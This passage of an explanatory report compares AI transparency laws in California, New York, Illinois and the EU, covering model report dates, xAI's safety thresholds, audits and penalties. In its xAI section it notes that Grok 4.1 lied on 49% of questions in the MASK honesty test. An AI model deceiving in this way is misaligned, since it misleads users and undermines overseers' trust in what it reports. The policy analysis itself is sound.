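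Google's most important finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alert on "Cyber Uplift Level 1", concerned that kind of help. Google could argue that the law didn't cover this assessment, but it might still have to mention the alert as one of the "other steps" under its framework, because it responded by testing more often and bringing forward its safeguards.

### Reports published under SB 53

The dates of some of the companies' newer reports raise questions under the law. Meta's report on Muse Spark is dated 20 days after the model's announcement, and SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the launch. These dates do not prove that either company broke the law, because each may have published an earlier version or a separate short report, and the law may not cover the models if their training used too little computing power. But the attorney general could ask for the publication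 records in cases like these.

Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions no external tests of dangerous capabilities. If there were none, Google should presumably have said so, though SB 53 doesn't make this explicit. Google may have covered the point in another document.

xAI shows how much freedom the law gives a company in setting its own standards. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI updated its safety framework and declared that it complied with the law. The framework has two numerical limits. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, the honesty test. Grok 4.1 had lied on 49% of them a month earlier, so it would have passed by a single point.

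Neither limit concerns how much a model knows about dangerous subjects. The framework lists the Virology Capabilities Test among its benchmarks but gives no score at which a model would become too risky. SpaceXAI later called Grok 4.5's biological knowledge "sub-threshold", but this version of the framework contains no threshold that the phrase could refer to. xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds.

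xAI promised only that it "may publish" certain information and would share benchmark results with "relevant audiences". SB 53 still requires a public report, whatever xAI's framework contains. But the cautious wording may reduce the company's legal risk, because a developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. A company that sets strict thresholds therefore exposes itself to more claims than one that sets vague ones, which is a poor incentive in a law meant to encourage openness.

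### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including its definitions and what the report on each model must contain. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

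| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Public report on each new model | Summaries of risk assessments, results and external testers' part | Same as California | Includes summaries of risk assessments |
| Safety framework | Describe the company's approach | Describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject | Publish, and update every year |
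| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York's law, the words "in detail" apply only to a company's framework, so a developer could write a long policy and still publish a two-sentence summary of its tests on a particular model. The state's rule-making power may matter more over time. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can consider additional publication requirements if these would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to report baselines or the number of attempts without a new law, although the text does not oblige it to.

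New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But it reduced its penalties to bring them closer to California's. The original act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois added the independent audit that California had dropped. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, and Illinois is the only one of the three states with such a requirement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

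The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This partly addresses the worry about testers paid by the companies they test, though a company still hires its own auditor and could prefer a lenient one. In its report, the auditor describes its methods and any conflicts of interest. It must also explain each way the developer departed from the law and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

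The auditor checks only compliance, which limits how much an audit can improve a thin safety report. The auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the published summary matches the internal results, and whether outside testers received the model when the company says they did. Readers of a model card cannot check any of these. But if the framework sets a weak threshold or the law accepts a two-sentence summary, a developer can pass the audit without telling the public anything more.

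In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over a thin or late report. PauseAI took its complaint about Google to the press, but it could not take it to court in California. California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force until the end of 2026. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can receive it, and a far smaller share for Google or Meta. A fine that size is unlikely to delay a major launch, but a public finding that the company had broken the law might worry its customers and investors more.

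### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than California's law. By default it treats a model as posing "systemic risk" once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can also consider other criteria such as the number of users, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

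A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, developers give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model before putting it on the market. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

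The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The EU can fine a developer far more than any of the three states can, but its rules mainly require developers to give the regulator a detailed report, which the public may never see.
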